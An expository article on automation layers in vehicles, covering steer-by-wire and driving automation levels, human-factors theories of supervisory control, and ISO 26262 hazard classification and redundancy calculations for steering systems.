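# Automation layers between operators and machines: how they change control and how their safety is verified

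## What stands between the operator and the machine

Automation layers are the devices, programs and remote people that come between a machine's operator and the physical process they want to control. A layer receives the operator's command, or information about the machine's state, and uses it to determine what to pass on. For example, a computer that reads the angle of a steering wheel and calculates how far the front wheels should turn is a layer, but a steel rod that only transmits the steering wheel's rotation is not. Airliners, ships and chemical plants have had such layers for decades. Cars acquired most of theirs later, and public roads now have nearly every arrangement, from cars with plain steering columns to driverless taxis that send questions to a person in a distant office.

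Three terms are useful for comparing these arrangements. *Feedback* is the information the operator receives about the machine's state, through force, motion, sound or a display. *Authority* is the power to prevail when the operator and a layer give different commands. A *mode* is a state of the system that determines what an operator's action does, so the same action can have different effects in different modes. The table shows how steering a car works under successive arrangements, though real cars combine several of them.

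| Arrangement | What the person commands | What the layer works out | What comes back to the person | Who or what prevails in a conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering column | Angle of the front wheels | Nothing | Road forces through the column | Driver |
| Power assistance | Angle of the front wheels | How much force to add | Road forces, lighter than without the motor | Driver, who can steer without the motor |
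| Steer-by-wire | A request for a steering angle | Front-wheel angle, and resistance at the steering wheel | Force from a motor at the steering wheel | Software, the only path to the front wheels |
| Stability control | Direction of travel | Which wheels to brake in a skid | Sudden braking, a warning light | Layer at the brakes, driver at the steering |
| Lane keeping | Direction of travel | A small correction towards the lane | A tug or vibration at the wheel | Driver, by steering harder |
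| Partial automation | Speed setting, and when to switch on | Continuous steering and speed | Display, movement of car and wheel | Driver, by steering or braking |
| Automated driving system | A destination, or when to switch on | The whole driving task | Display, movement of the car | System, until a driver takes over (if the car allows it) |
| Remote assistance | An answer or a suggested path | How to drive, given the answer | Camera images and vehicle data | Automated driving system |

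### From the steering column to steer-by-wire

In an ordinary car, the steering wheel turns a column, the column turns a small gear, and the gear slides a toothed bar that turns the front wheels, as Jalopnik's *What Are The Pros And Cons Of Steer-By-Wire Technology?* explains. The gears fix how far the front wheels turn for a given turn of the steering wheel. Forces from the road travel back through the same parts to the driver's hands.

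Power assistance adds force but leaves the steering column in place. A sensor measures how hard the driver is turning, and software sets the torque of an electric motor that helps. In November 2026, Honda recalled 635,808 vehicles in which this assistance could fail, after one reported injury (Miller, 2026, *Honda recalls more than 635,000 vehicles over steering defect*). *Recall: Acura and Honda Vehicles Are Losing Power Steering* (CarComplaints.com, 2026) gives Honda's explanation. The supplier's steering software contained an error in a calculation for the Driver Attention Monitor, a feature that looks for signs of an inattentive driver. Under certain conditions the program divided by zero, and the supplier had wrongly configured it to respond by switching off the assistance. A fault in one layer had therefore disabled another. The steering wheel suddenly became heavy, especially at low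 speed, but the driver could still turn the front wheels through the column.

In *by-wire control*, electrical signals replace the mechanical link between the operator's lever, pedal or wheel and the machine. In steer-by-wire, a sensor reads the steering wheel, a computer calculates an angle for the front wheels, and a motor on the axle turns them to that angle. The driver feels no forces from the road through the steering wheel unless engineers recreate them. Autocar's *I tested the tech that will allow Mercedes and Nio to ditch steering columns* describes a system from the German supplier ZF in which torque sensors on the axle send a signal to the steering wheel, where two worm drives push with or against each other to recreate the load. Mercedes-Benz calculates the contact between tyre and road from the forces that pull the steered wheels straight, and leaves out unwanted vibration from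 rough surfaces, so the driver feels only what the manufacturer has chosen to reproduce.

ZF's engineers told Autocar that moving from electric power steering to steer-by-wire changes steering feel less than moving from hydraulic to electric did. ZF sells steer-by-wire systems, but the argument is reasonable because an electric motor already shapes much of what drivers feel in a conventional car.

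In the LS9 Hyper, a large Chinese SUV from IM Motors, the steering ratio ranges from 4.5:1 to 14.2:1, according to Gasgoo's *Get Million-Yuan Chassis Tech for 300,000 Yuan* (2026). If the driver turns the steering wheel by 45 degrees, the front wheels turn by 10 degrees at 4.5:1 and by about 3 degrees at 14.2:1. Software sets the ratio based on the car's speed and the selected driving style, so the same hand movement has different effects in different modes.

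The missing column matters most when something fails. Regulators long required a mechanical link because, in the words of UNECE (2004), the United Nations body that drafts vehicle rules, such a link "if amply dimensioned, has been regarded as not being liable to failure". A circuit board can't be regarded that way, so steer-by-wire must be *fail-operational*, meaning able to keep steering after a fault, whereas the assistance in the Hondas could switch off.

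### Layers that steer or brake without a command

Stability control compares where the driver is steering with how the car is rotating. When the two diverge, as in a skid, it brakes individual wheels to bring the car back into line. A driver with one brake pedal can't do this, so the layer adds an ability and takes away little of the driver's control. Lane keeping comes closer to competing with the driver, who is also steering. A camera finds the lane markings, and the steering motor nudges the car back when it drifts. UN Regulation 79, as published on EUR-Lex, the European Union's law database, describes such systems as ones in which the driver "remains in primary control" and the steering system may help.

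In a car with a steering column, the driver can physically overpower the lane-keeping motor. In a steer-by-wire car, the driver's input and the lane-keeping correction are both signals, and rules that programmers wrote in advance determine how the car steers. The driver may well still be able to override the correction, but only if those rules give the driver's input priority.

Partial automation steers and controls speed continuously, but the driver must watch the road the whole time. The driver's work becomes *supervisory control*, which means setting goals for an automatic controller, watching it and stepping in when needed.

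Engineers and lawmakers classify driving automation systems by the levels in *J3016* (2021), a standard from the American engineering society SAE International. The joint edition with the International Organization for Standardization, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, names six levels: no driving automation (Level 0), driver assistance (1), and partial (2), conditional (3), high (4) and full (5) driving automation. At Level 1 the system handles either steering or speed, and at Level 2 it handles both. The levels describe how the work is divided between person and system, not how well the system performs, so a Level 2 system may steer more smoothly than a Level 3 one.

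### Automated driving and the remote assistant

From Level 3 upwards, the car has an *automated driving system*. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2018) quotes a definition of this as hardware and software that can together perform the entire driving task on a sustained basis, even if only in certain conditions. The conditions in which the system is designed to work, including roads, weather and speeds, are its *operational design domain*. A system might drive only on motorways below a set speed, or only within one city. Level 5 systems have no such limits.

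When a Level 3 car's system cannot continue, it asks a person to take over, and that person must be ready to do so. A Level 4 car in the same situation has to reach a *minimal risk condition* by itself, which is a stopped or otherwise stable state such as standing on the hard shoulder. It may still alert the people inside. Proginn's *数百家自动驾驶公司都在关注 !「SAE 分级」更新版全部重点出炉*, a Chinese comparison of the SAE standard's editions, quotes the 2021 text, under which a passenger need not respond to such an alert and the alert is not a "request to intervene".

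A Level 4 car with nobody at the wheel can still meet a situation it cannot resolve, such as a lorry blocking the lane. Remote staff can then do one of two very different jobs. In *remote driving*, a distant person steers and brakes, so any delay in the radio link delays control. In *remote assistance*, the person supplies advice or answers, and the vehicle continues to drive itself. SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021) lists the addition of both terms among that year's more important changes. Under the vocabulary from BSI (2023), the British national standards body, remote assistance does not include the driving task, the fallback when the system fails, or any immediate safety-critical intervention. An assistant may tell the car that it can pass the lorry on the left, but the car must still detect an oncoming cyclist and brake.

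BSI also allows the assistant to give the system revised goals or tasks, so the assistant can influence what the car does without touching a control. A wrong answer can send a correctly functioning car somewhere it should not go.

### Why engineers add layers

Some of the reasons for putting systems between the driver and the car are simple. A heavy car is hard to park without power assistance. Stability control works faster and more precisely than any driver. Lane keeping and automated driving are meant to counter human errors such as drifting out of a lane, looking at a phone or falling asleep.

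The reasons for removing the steering column are more mixed. When UNECE opened its steering rules to by-wire systems, it said that a car without a column is safer for its occupants and that manufacturers can more easily build the same model with the wheel on the left or the right. ZF's engineers also told Autocar that removing the column improves safety, because a crash can push the column back into the cabin, and that potholes no longer jerk the wheel in the driver's hands. Without a column, designers gain legroom and can make the steering wheel flatter.

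A steer-by-wire system still costs four to five times as much as a conventional one, according to *法規開綠燈 中國10款新車密集搭載 線控轉向產業化加速突破*, on the Taiwanese financial site 鉅亨網. A roadmap from China's society of automotive engineers set a cost target of under 4,000 yuan (about $600) for 2025 and forecast 2,500 to 3,000 yuan by 2030, according to *车企扎堆落地线控底盘，上车门槛降至20万元级* (2026), on China National Radio's site, 央广网.

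Manufacturers also claim that steer-by-wire can be safer than a mechanical link. 央广网 reports that Pei Yichen, a technical director at IM Motors, supported this by pointing to airliners, whose accident rate fell sharply after by-wire control arrived 40 years ago. This is weak evidence, because engines, navigation, pilot training and collision warnings all improved over the same decades, and private cars don't get the maintenance that airliners do. Steer-by-wire may be safer with enough redundancy, but that has to be shown for cars.

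The industry also argues for steer-by-wire as preparation for future automated driving. 鉅亨網 reports a consensus that automation at Level 4 and above must rely on fully decoupled by-wire systems. That claim is too strong, because Waymo's driverless Jaguars have carried passengers for years with an ordinary steering wheel and column. Steer-by-wire does let the front wheels turn while the steering wheel stays still, as Jalopnik notes.

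### Steer-by-wire in production cars by late 2026

Infiniti sold a steer-by-wire car, the Q50, from 2013, with a clutch that could reconnect the steering column if the electronics failed. Tesla's Cybertruck, which reached customers in late 2023, has no column to fall back on. The first such car in China was NIO's ET9, according to New Atlas' *BYD just killed the steering wheel as we know it*. Regulators cleared the ET9 for sale in November 2024, according to ChinaEVHome's *China Issues Steer-by-Wire Standard with NIO Leading Implementation* (2025), and deliveries began in early 2025, when Chinese rules still generally required a mechanical link.

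That requirement ended on July 1, 2026, when a new national steering standard took effect, and cars followed within weeks. IM Motors launched the LS9 Hyper on July 16, alongside a steer-by-wire edition of the LS9 at 319,800 yuan (about $47,000). In September, Li Auto launched the i9 at 369,800 yuan with steer-by-wire as standard, and XPeng was taking advance orders for its GX Ultra at 399,800 yuan. That month IM also put steer-by-wire on every version of the smaller LS6, at list prices from 202,900 yuan, more than a third below the entry price about ten weeks earlier.

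BYD added the Tai 9 in November. The version whose steering wheel folds into the dashboard costs 329,900 yuan. The wheel has a conventional full rim. Potter (2026), in *BYD Puts A Folding Steering Wheel Into Production*, notes that China's revised rules effectively bar new yoke-style wheels, the cut-off shape that Tesla made popular.

The main European example is the Mercedes EQS, an electric luxury saloon. Buyers have been able to order it with steer-by-wire since October 6, 2026, in every market where Mercedes sells the car, according to Auto.cz's *Mercedes-Benz začal nabízet sériové řízení po drátě*. According to autorevue's *Steer-by-Wire* (2026), the option costs 3,000 euros in Austria, including rear wheels that steer by up to ten degrees, and the steering wheel turns only 170 degrees from lock to lock. The steering wheel in an ordinary car takes several turns to go from one lock to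 the other.

The EQS's by-wire steering has two signal paths, so it still works if one fails. If the whole system fails, the rear-axle steering and the braking of individual wheels can still influence the car's direction, though Auto.cz cautions that these do not fully replace working front steering. Mercedes-Benz cites more than a million test kilometres. At an average of 50 kilometres per hour, that is about 20,000 hours, which is enough to expose common faults but far too little to measure how often rare ones occur. Mercedes still sells the car with conventional steering, which Consumer Reports welcomed because by-wire steering with a yoke can take a lot of practice.

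Several companies claim to have been first, and some of these claims are better supported than others. Mercedes claims only to be the first German manufacturer to offer the technology, which fits the record. BYD's claim to the first folding steering wheel in a production car also seems sound, because New Atlas found earlier ones only at motor shows, and the rival wheel that the supplier Autoliv and the start-up Tensor presented in January 2026 is for a car that has no delivery date.

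The American supplier Nexteer (2026) headlined its April 2026 announcement "Nexteer's Global First Steer-by-Wire Goes into Production", which could be mistaken for a claim to a world first. The announcement's text and S&P Global's *Nexteer Automotive starts series production of Steer-by-Wire system* both describe the system as Nexteer's own first in mass production. NIO's ET9, with ZF's steer-by-wire system, had already been on the road for a year.

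Nexteer also claims that the unnamed customer's car is the world's first production passenger vehicle with a full by-wire chassis. The customer is probably Li Auto, because the Chinese version of the release, Nexteer's *耐世特全球首個線控轉向系統量產* (2026), calls the chassis 完全體 ("complete form"), the same phrase 鉅亨網 uses for Li Auto's L9 Livis. That car combines steer-by-wire with electric brakes that need no hydraulic fluid. Both the world-first claim and Nexteer's claim to the first approval of such a system in the strictest automotive safety class rest on the company's word.

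ClubAlfa's *Peugeot plans seven new models by 2030* reports that Peugeot plans to put steer-by-wire in its small e-208 in the second half of 2027, which would take the technology well below the luxury class in Europe. Gasgoo's *Mandatory National Standard for Automotive Steering Released, Effective July 1* explains that China's new standard requires a warning when the energy store of a steer-by-wire system ages. But most of the steer-by-wire models on sale in December 2026 had been with customers for less than six months, and nobody yet knows how their steering will behave after ten years.

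## Theory: what a new layer does to the control loop

A driver who keeps a car in its lane looks at where the car is heading, compares that with where it should go, turns the steering wheel and looks again. Control engineers call this a closed loop because the result of each action guides the next. A new layer sits inside the loop and can change what the driver's command means, what the driver sees and feels in return, how long each cycle takes, and whether the driver's or the machine's command takes effect when the two conflict.

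### The command changes meaning

*Beyond Levels of Automation* (Flemisch, Herzberger and colleagues, 2024) divides driving into navigation (choosing the route), guidance (choosing the path and manoeuvre) and control (steering and braking to keep the car on its path).

Even with a plain steering column, the driver controls the car's position only indirectly. According to the lecture slides in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Manual Control II*, the angle of the steering wheel determines how fast the car's heading changes, and the heading determines how fast the car moves sideways. Drivers learn to manage both steps without thinking about them.

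Partial automation takes over both. The driver's command is a path, usually the middle of the lane, and a computer finds the steering angles. With an automated driving system, the command may be only a destination. As each command covers more of the journey, the person can specify less about how the car drives. Suppose the car is about to pass too close to a parked lorry. A driver steering by hand turns the wheel slightly. A driver using partial automation often has no command for "half a metre to the left", and has to steer against the system or switch it off. A passenger who has entered a destination may be able to do nothing except ask the car to stop.

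### Feedback disappears or comes from software

Lee and Seppelt's *Human Factors in Automation Design* describes several ways automation alters feedback. Automated lane keeping may leave drivers their view of the road but remove the forces they used to feel while steering. When paper mills moved operators from the factory floor to control rooms, screens replaced the vibrations, sounds and smells that many had relied on. Other systems combine raw readings into a single display, such as a ship's position on an electronic chart. The display is easy to read, but it can hide the loss of one of those readings.

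With steer-by-wire, the driver depends on software for the feel of the road. When a mechanical column connects the steering wheel to the front tyres, the wheel goes light as they lose grip on ice. Without that connection, it goes light only if the software estimates the grip correctly and reduces the resistance. If the estimate is wrong, the feel of the wheel misleads the driver about how much grip the tyres have.

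### Delay uses up the margin for error

In the 1960s, the American control engineer Duane McRuer and his colleagues studied people who watched a randomly drifting line on a screen and used a small stick to hold it on a mark. When the line responded sluggishly, people learned to anticipate. When it responded at once, they smoothed their movements. Yet person and machine together behaved in much the same way each time. McRuer's *crossover model* describes this joint behaviour:

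rate of correction now = ω × the error τ seconds ago

The *crossover frequency*, ω (omega), measures how fast the person corrects a given error. The total delay, τ (tau), includes the person's reaction time and every delay in the machine. If ω is 3 radians per second and τ is 0.3 seconds, a driver whose car points one degree off course turns it back at three degrees per second, but is responding to where it pointed 0.3 seconds earlier.

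Now suppose the car weaves from side to side. The driver's corrections shrink a slow weave and barely affect a very fast one. At the crossover frequency, here one weave every 2.1 seconds, the correction is exactly as large as the error, so its timing decides what happens. Engineers measure timing in degrees, with 360° for one complete weave. A correction takes time to build up, which puts it 90° behind the error, and the delay puts it a further ω·τ behind. If the total reaches 180°, the correction comes half a weave late. By then the car has swung to the other side, and the correction pushes it further out. The *phase margin* is how far the loop is from that point:

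phase margin = 180° − 90° − ω·τ = 90° − ω·τ

The product ω·τ is in radians, and multiplying it by 57.3 converts it to degrees. At 3 radians per second and a delay of 0.3 seconds, it is 0.9 radians, or about 52°, which leaves a margin of 38°. The table shows the effect of longer delays, and its last column comes from solving the model's equation.

| Crossover frequency | Total delay | Phase lost to delay | Phase margin | Time for a weave to fade to a twentieth |
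|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 rad/s | 0.30 s | 52° | 38° | About 2 s |
| 3 rad/s | 0.45 s | 77° | 13° | About 13 s |
| 3 rad/s | 0.52 s | 90° | 0° | It never fades |
| 2 rad/s | 0.45 s | 52° | 38° | About 3.5 s |

When a gust pushes the car off course, a driver with a margin of 38° overshoots a little and then settles. At 13°, the car seems to respond late to each correction, and each weave is nearly two-thirds as large as the one before. The driver can restore the margin by correcting more gently, as in the last row, but this increases the errors from slowly changing disturbances, such as a shifting crosswind, by about half.

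The human share of the delay is typically 0.1 to 0.25 seconds, according to MIT OpenCourseWare. Sensors, computers, motors and radio links add the rest. The extra 0.15 seconds in the example is an illustrative figure that wasn't measured on any car. Onboard electronics should need much less, but a video link to a remote driver could plausibly take that long.

A layer can also shorten the human's share of the delay. One highly trained pilot in these experiments had a delay of about 0.43 seconds when the stick set the line's acceleration and about 0.14 seconds when it set the line's speed. The delay was shorter with speed control because the pilot no longer had to anticipate. A flight computer that makes the same change for a real aircraft may therefore remove more delay than it adds.

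The model assumes that the person gives full attention to a single error and can't foresee it. But drivers see a bend coming and start to turn before any error appears, so extra delay should matter less in ordinary cornering than in a gust, a skid or a swerve round an obstacle.

### Authority and modes

Authority can differ between functions in the same car. Lane keeping usually yields to the driver, but automatic emergency braking may act before the driver has moved. Flemisch and colleagues argue that capability, authority, control and responsibility should be consistent with one another. They are inconsistent when a driver is legally responsible but can't overrule the computer or has no time to do so.

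Adding layers also increases the number of modes. Three functions that a driver can switch on and off separately, such as speed control, lane centring and automatic lane changes, give eight combinations. *Mode confusion* is a mistaken belief about which mode the system is in, and a *mode error* is an action that would be right in one mode but is wrong in the current one. For example, a driver may rest their hands loosely on the wheel while lane centring is on. If the lane markings fade and the function switches off, the same loose grip lets the car drift. On a straight road the car behaves the same for the first second or two, so the driver can learn of the change only from a symbol or a sound.

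According to research reviewed in *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022), mode errors are more likely when a system has many modes and when it can change mode by itself. The paper also lists accidents in aviation, shipping and industry in which such errors played a part. Flemisch and colleagues see this risk as a reason to offer drivers fewer modes than the technology allows. SAE levels help engineers describe a system, but drivers have to deal with its modes and the transitions between them.

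### Sheridan: the operator becomes a supervisor

Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at MIT, developed the theory of supervisory control, in which a machine runs the fast part of the control loop. The human supervisor has to set goals, watch the machine, step in, diagnose problems and learn from experience.

Sheridan's model places two computers between the person and the process (Inagaki, 2018, *監視制御とは*). One interprets the person's instructions and presents information in a form people can understand. The other is close to the process and runs the feedback control.

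This arrangement largely solves the problem of delay. With a delay of 0.45 seconds, a supervisor who adjusts goals at 0.3 radians per second loses only about 8° of phase, whereas a person steering at 3 radians per second loses 77°. Remote assistance can therefore tolerate a slow link better than remote driving can. But the supervisor knows the process only through what the first computer presents, and must rejoin the fast loop if the second computer fails.

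### Bainbridge: the leftover tasks

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained why this rejoining is so hard. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote mainly about process plants, with some examples from aircraft. Her argument runs as follows:

1. Designers automate the tasks that they know how to automate. The operator keeps the rest, which may be "an arbitrary collection of tasks" with little support.
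2. Much of what remains is watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.
3. People watch badly for rare events. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened.
4. Manual skill fades without practice, especially the sense of how much to correct and when. A practised operator moves a process smoothly to a new level, while an unpractised one makes it swing around the target.
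5. Knowledge fades as well. Operators learn how a process behaves by controlling it, and they need time to build up a picture of its current state. Some manual operators came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get this picture.
6. Takeovers usually happen when something has gone wrong, which is when the operator needs more skill than usual and a lighter workload.

Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" concludes that automation gives the operator a task that only someone already in continuous control could do. The most successful automated systems seldom need an operator to intervene, so their operators may need the most training.

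If a company installs a computer because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can, the operator monitoring it can't check its decisions as they are made. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

Some of these premises apply to cars better than others. Most people who use partial automation still drive manually on other roads, so their skills may fade slowly if at all. De Winter and colleagues found little experimental evidence for this kind of deskilling, partly because a proper test would need one group to give up automation for a long time. The premise about current knowledge applies more strongly to cars, because a driver may have only seconds to work out what is happening, while a plant operator may have minutes.

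Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown where shutting down is simple and cheap, and automatic responses to failures that unfold within seconds. The same reasoning underlies the minimal risk condition of a Level 4 car. To prepare operators for slower failures, she suggested that they control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator.

Lee and Seppelt describe a related effect, *clumsy automation*, which makes easy work easier and hard work harder. An aircraft's flight management computer reduces pilots' work in level flight, when they have little to do, but they must program it as they prepare to land. A car that steers itself along an empty motorway and returns control to the driver at roadworks would also fit this description.

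### Norman: poor feedback

The American cognitive scientist Donald Norman accepted many of these observations, but argued in *The "Problem" of Automation* (Norman, 1989; published by the Royal Society in 1990) that the harm comes from poor feedback, not from the amount of automation.

One of Norman's cases was a fuel leak in an airliner. As one wing grew lighter, the autopilot kept the aircraft level by slowly turning the control wheel. The crew found the leak only because the second officer noticed an odd reading on a fuel gauge. Norman asked readers to imagine that the captain had handed control to the first officer instead of the autopilot. The flying would be just as automatic for the captain, but a first officer would probably have remarked that the aircraft needed more and more correction.

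Norman also described a 1979 commuter aircraft crash that involved no automation. The captain became incapacitated during the approach, and the first officer didn't realise because this captain hardly ever answered his calls anyway. The case supports the claim that missing feedback can be enough to cause an accident, but it doesn't show that more automation does no harm. It also weakens the thought experiment, since a human colleague can fail as silently as an autopilot.

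Norman conceded that the information about the fuel leak was technically available, because anyone in the cockpit could have seen the wheel turning. In an informal simulator replay, the second officer missed it again despite having read the report. "Feedback" in Norman's sense therefore has to mean information that the operator notices. Unless researchers specify in advance what counts as a good display, they can explain any failure afterwards by calling the display bad.

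The two diagnoses are closer than Norman's title suggests. Bainbridge had already warned that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by correcting for it, and wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. Norman did think the amount of automation mattered. He considered existing systems capable enough to take over from people but not to handle every abnormality or to report on themselves, and he wanted them to be either simpler or more intelligent. In a later essay on cars, he summed up his old argument by saying that automation is most dangerous when it is "mostly there", because supervisors become complacent.

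Norman and Bainbridge still differ on the remedy. Norman's view implies that a system can keep its supervisor ready to act by keeping that person well informed, while Bainbridge's implies that a supervisor who is out of practice will take over badly even when well informed. Cars are a hard test for either remedy because, as Norman noted, a driver has perhaps one second to respond to a failure, while an aircrew may have minutes.

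### Sharing the wheel or taking turns

Both diagnoses assume that the machine controls while the person watches. Sheridan and his colleague William Verplank had described two alternatives in 1978. In *traded control*, person and machine do the same task at different times, while in *shared control* they do it at the same time.

Partial automation that steers until the driver takes over is traded control. The main form of shared control in cars is *haptic*, which means it works through touch. A motor applies a modest force to the steering wheel while the driver applies their own, and the combined force turns the front wheels. The driver feels which way the computer is steering and can give way or resist without switching it off. In a steer-by-wire car, software could also blend the two commands without passing any force to the driver's hands, but the driver would then no longer feel what the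 computer is doing.

De Winter and colleagues wrote their paper as a debate. In it, Abbink argues that drivers who remain responsible should share control with the computer, because they then keep their hands on the wheel, keep practising, and feel the system's mistakes as they develop. If the computer cuts out before a bend, they are already steering. Haptic shared control would supply the feedback that Norman asked for and much of the practice that Bainbridge thought necessary.

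De Winter replies that shared control keeps human error in the loop. When driver and computer agree, the guidance force may be too faint to feel, so the driver can't tell whether the system is on. When they disagree, for instance over a lane change, they push against each other. Research on motor learning suggests that constant physical guidance can hamper learning, so shared control might erode skill too.

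He also estimates collision rates for emergency steering, based on one simulator experiment. If the automation acts correctly in 99% of emergencies, he expects 10 collisions per 1,000 emergencies when it steers alone, 55 when it shares control with strong guidance, and 228 with weak guidance. These figures are a good reason to let the machine act alone in a sudden emergency. They have little bearing on Abbink's main worry, which is that a driver will watch a nearly perfect system for months and then have to take over when it fails.

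Petermeijer proposes a compromise based on how complex the surroundings are. On a simple motorway, the system can foresee its limits and warn the driver early, so the two can take turns driving. In busier traffic, the system may fail without warning, and a driver who already shares the steering can respond sooner. In the most complex streets, he expects that even shared control will have to give way to manual driving. The paper presents this as a hypothesis, and the boundaries will move as automation improves.

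### What each theory predicts

| Theory | Prediction | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Crossover model | With more delay, people weave or correct more gently, above all when they can't see the disturbance coming | People correct as briskly and as steadily as before |
| Mode confusion | Errors increase with the number of modes and with changes that the system makes by itself | Error rates stay the same in simpler systems |
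| Bainbridge | People who have lost practice or current knowledge take over badly, even with good displays | With good displays, they do as well as people who have been in control |
| Norman | With the same automation, displays that report growing trouble bring earlier and better takeovers | People notice the reports but take over no better |
| Shared control (Abbink) | After a silent failure, drivers who were steering with the system recover better than drivers who were watching it | Both groups recover equally well |
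| Traded control (de Winter) | Reliable automation that acts alone prevents more crashes than poor takeovers cause | Total crashes are lower when drivers share control |

An experiment to decide between Bainbridge and Norman would have to compare people who are in practice with people who are not, as well as changing the display, because both expect better displays to help. The frequency of failures matters too. De Winter and colleagues cite the "lumberjack hypothesis" of the psychologist Christopher Wickens and his co-authors: the better automation performs in routine use, the worse the consequences when it fails. An experiment that shows each participant several failures in an hour may keep them alert, and so underestimate the consequences for a driver whose first failure comes after a year.

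## Hazard analysis and failure-rate targets

Before anyone has driven with a new layer, engineers have to decide how reliable it must be. They list what the layer could do wrong, judge how bad each result would be, and set stricter requirements for the worse cases. In the car industry they follow ISO 26262, a standard that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in 2011 and revised in 2018. It covers hazards from malfunctioning electronics and software, but not how well a system performs when it works as designed, according to ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2018).

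### From a hazard to a safety class

Analysts take one hazard at a time, such as a car that steers without a command, and place it in a driving situation. They assume the failure has happened and rate three things. *Severity* is how badly the likely crash would hurt people. *Exposure* is how much of the time the car is in a situation where the failure would be dangerous. *Controllability* is how likely the driver, or someone else involved, would be to avoid the harm by reacting in time.

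| Class | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Practically never | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light or moderate injuries | Very low | At least 99% of drivers avoid harm |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Low, under 1% of driving time | At least 90% avoid harm |
| 3 | Survival uncertain, or death | Medium, 1% to 10% | Fewer than 90% avoid harm |
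| 4 | (no such class) | High, over 10% | (no such class) |

The three ratings determine the hazard's *Automotive Safety Integrity Level* (ASIL), from A to D. The standard has a lookup table with 36 combinations, but adding the three class numbers gives the same answer. A total of 10 means ASIL D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Below 7, ordinary quality management is enough, and a hazard with a zero for any rating needs no ASIL.

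Becker, Brewer and colleagues (2018), in *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Steer-by-Wire Steering System With Active Steering*, applied the method for NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator. In one of their situations, a car on a country road at 100 to 130 km/h turns without a command and hits an oncoming car head-on. People may die (S3), drivers spend more than a tenth of their time on such roads at such speeds (E4), and the driver has little chance of correcting the car (C3). The three ratings add up to 10, so the hazard is ASIL D. Complete loss of steering got the same class, even though it would do little damage in a car park, because analysts must keep the strictest class that any situation produces.

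The first international standard specifically for these systems, ISO's *Road vehicles — Steer-by-wire systems — System safety guidelines* (2026), also puts loss of steering in ASIL D, along with self-steering and a blocked steering wheel. It rates loss of artificial steering feel as at least ASIL B. A driver who suddenly feels no resistance may turn too far but can still steer.

For components that fail at random, ISO 26262 suggests a target rate below 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour for ASIL D and below 10⁻⁷ for B and C. Nobody can calculate such a rate for a programming error, so for software and design the ASIL determines how rigorous the development and checking methods must be.

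### What an attentive driver is worth

If severity stays at S3 and exposure at E4, the class depends only on how well the analysts assume people can control the hazard. The class is D at C3, C at C2, and B at C1. A hazard rated C0 gets no class.

A companion study of lane centring, which NHTSA published in the same year, rates the same failure differently depending on the driver's attention. If the system stops steering without warning, the hazard is ASIL B when the driver is watching the road, and ASIL D when the driver's attention has wandered or the system operates at Levels 3 to 5. Four of the study's five hazards change class in this way. The exception is a system that steers too hard and takes the car out of its lane, which is ASIL D even with an attentive driver because the study assumes no limit on the system's force. A limit of, say, three newton-metres would let the driver overpower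 the system, but might also leave it unable to follow sharper bends.

The analysts considered two kinds of Level 2 system, those designed to keep the driver engaged and those that let the driver's attention lapse, because reports of misuse had convinced them that they couldn't assume drivers would pay attention. They cited one study in which inattentive drivers began to steer about 0.7 seconds after a warning, and others in which drivers took around 10 seconds to return their attention to the road. At 130 km/h, a car travels about 25 metres in 0.7 seconds and 360 metres in 10 seconds.

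Moving from ASIL B to D cuts the permitted rate of random failures by a factor of ten. A manufacturer that can argue that its drivers pay attention may be able to justify a lower ASIL and use cheaper hardware, so it has a financial interest in concluding that they do.

### Two channels and their common causes

Suppose that one steering channel, with its own sensor, computer and motor, fails at a rate λ (lambda) of 10⁻⁵ per hour, or once in 100,000 hours. That is a thousand times too often for ASIL D. With a second channel, the car loses its steering only if both fail:

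failures per hour ≈ λ × λ × T + β × λ

T is the number of hours a first failure can go unnoticed, and β (beta) is the share of each channel's failures that come from a *common cause*, an event that disables both channels at once. The table's last column assumes a million cars, each driven 300 hours a year.

| Arrangement | Failures per hour | Below 10⁻⁸? | Cars losing steering per year |
|---|---|---|---|
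| One channel | 10⁻⁵ | No | 3,000 |
| Two independent channels, T = 1 hour | 10⁻¹⁰ | Yes | 0.03 |
| Two channels, T = 1 hour, β = 1% | 10⁻⁷ | No | 30 |
| Three channels, β = 1% | 10⁻⁷ | No | 30 |
| Two independent channels, T = 300 hours | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | No | 9 |

If the channels are independent, the probability that both fail in the same hour is about 10⁻¹⁰, a hundred times lower than the target. But if 1% of failures have a common cause (β = 1%), the probability rises to about 10⁻⁷, ten times higher than the target. A third channel doesn't help, because the same event disables it too. Engineers have to reduce β to below 0.1% or make each channel more reliable.

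The 1% is illustrative, and the true share is hard to know in advance. Common causes include a shared battery, water in a shared connector, and heat in a box that holds both computers. Becker and colleagues therefore require a separate *common mode analysis*, in which engineers search the design for such causes. The standard also lets engineers build a strict function from parts of a lower class, but only if they can show that the parts are independent.

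Identical software is an extreme case. If two computers had run the program behind the Honda recall on the same data, they would have failed together. The calculation above would not have included this risk, because the failure-rate target covers only random hardware faults.

The last row of the table shows why hidden faults matter. A car with one dead channel steers normally, so the driver doesn't notice. Even if the two channels never fail from a common cause, the pair misses the target if a first failure can stay hidden for more than about 100 hours of driving. Becker and colleagues suggest that the system test itself every time the driver switches the car on or off.

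### Why the system must keep working

A *fail-safe* system responds to a fault by moving to a safe state, and often the simplest safe state is off. Power steering assistance can switch off because the driver can still steer through the column. Without the column, the driver no longer has that backup, so the system has to be *fail-operational*, meaning it keeps working after a fault.

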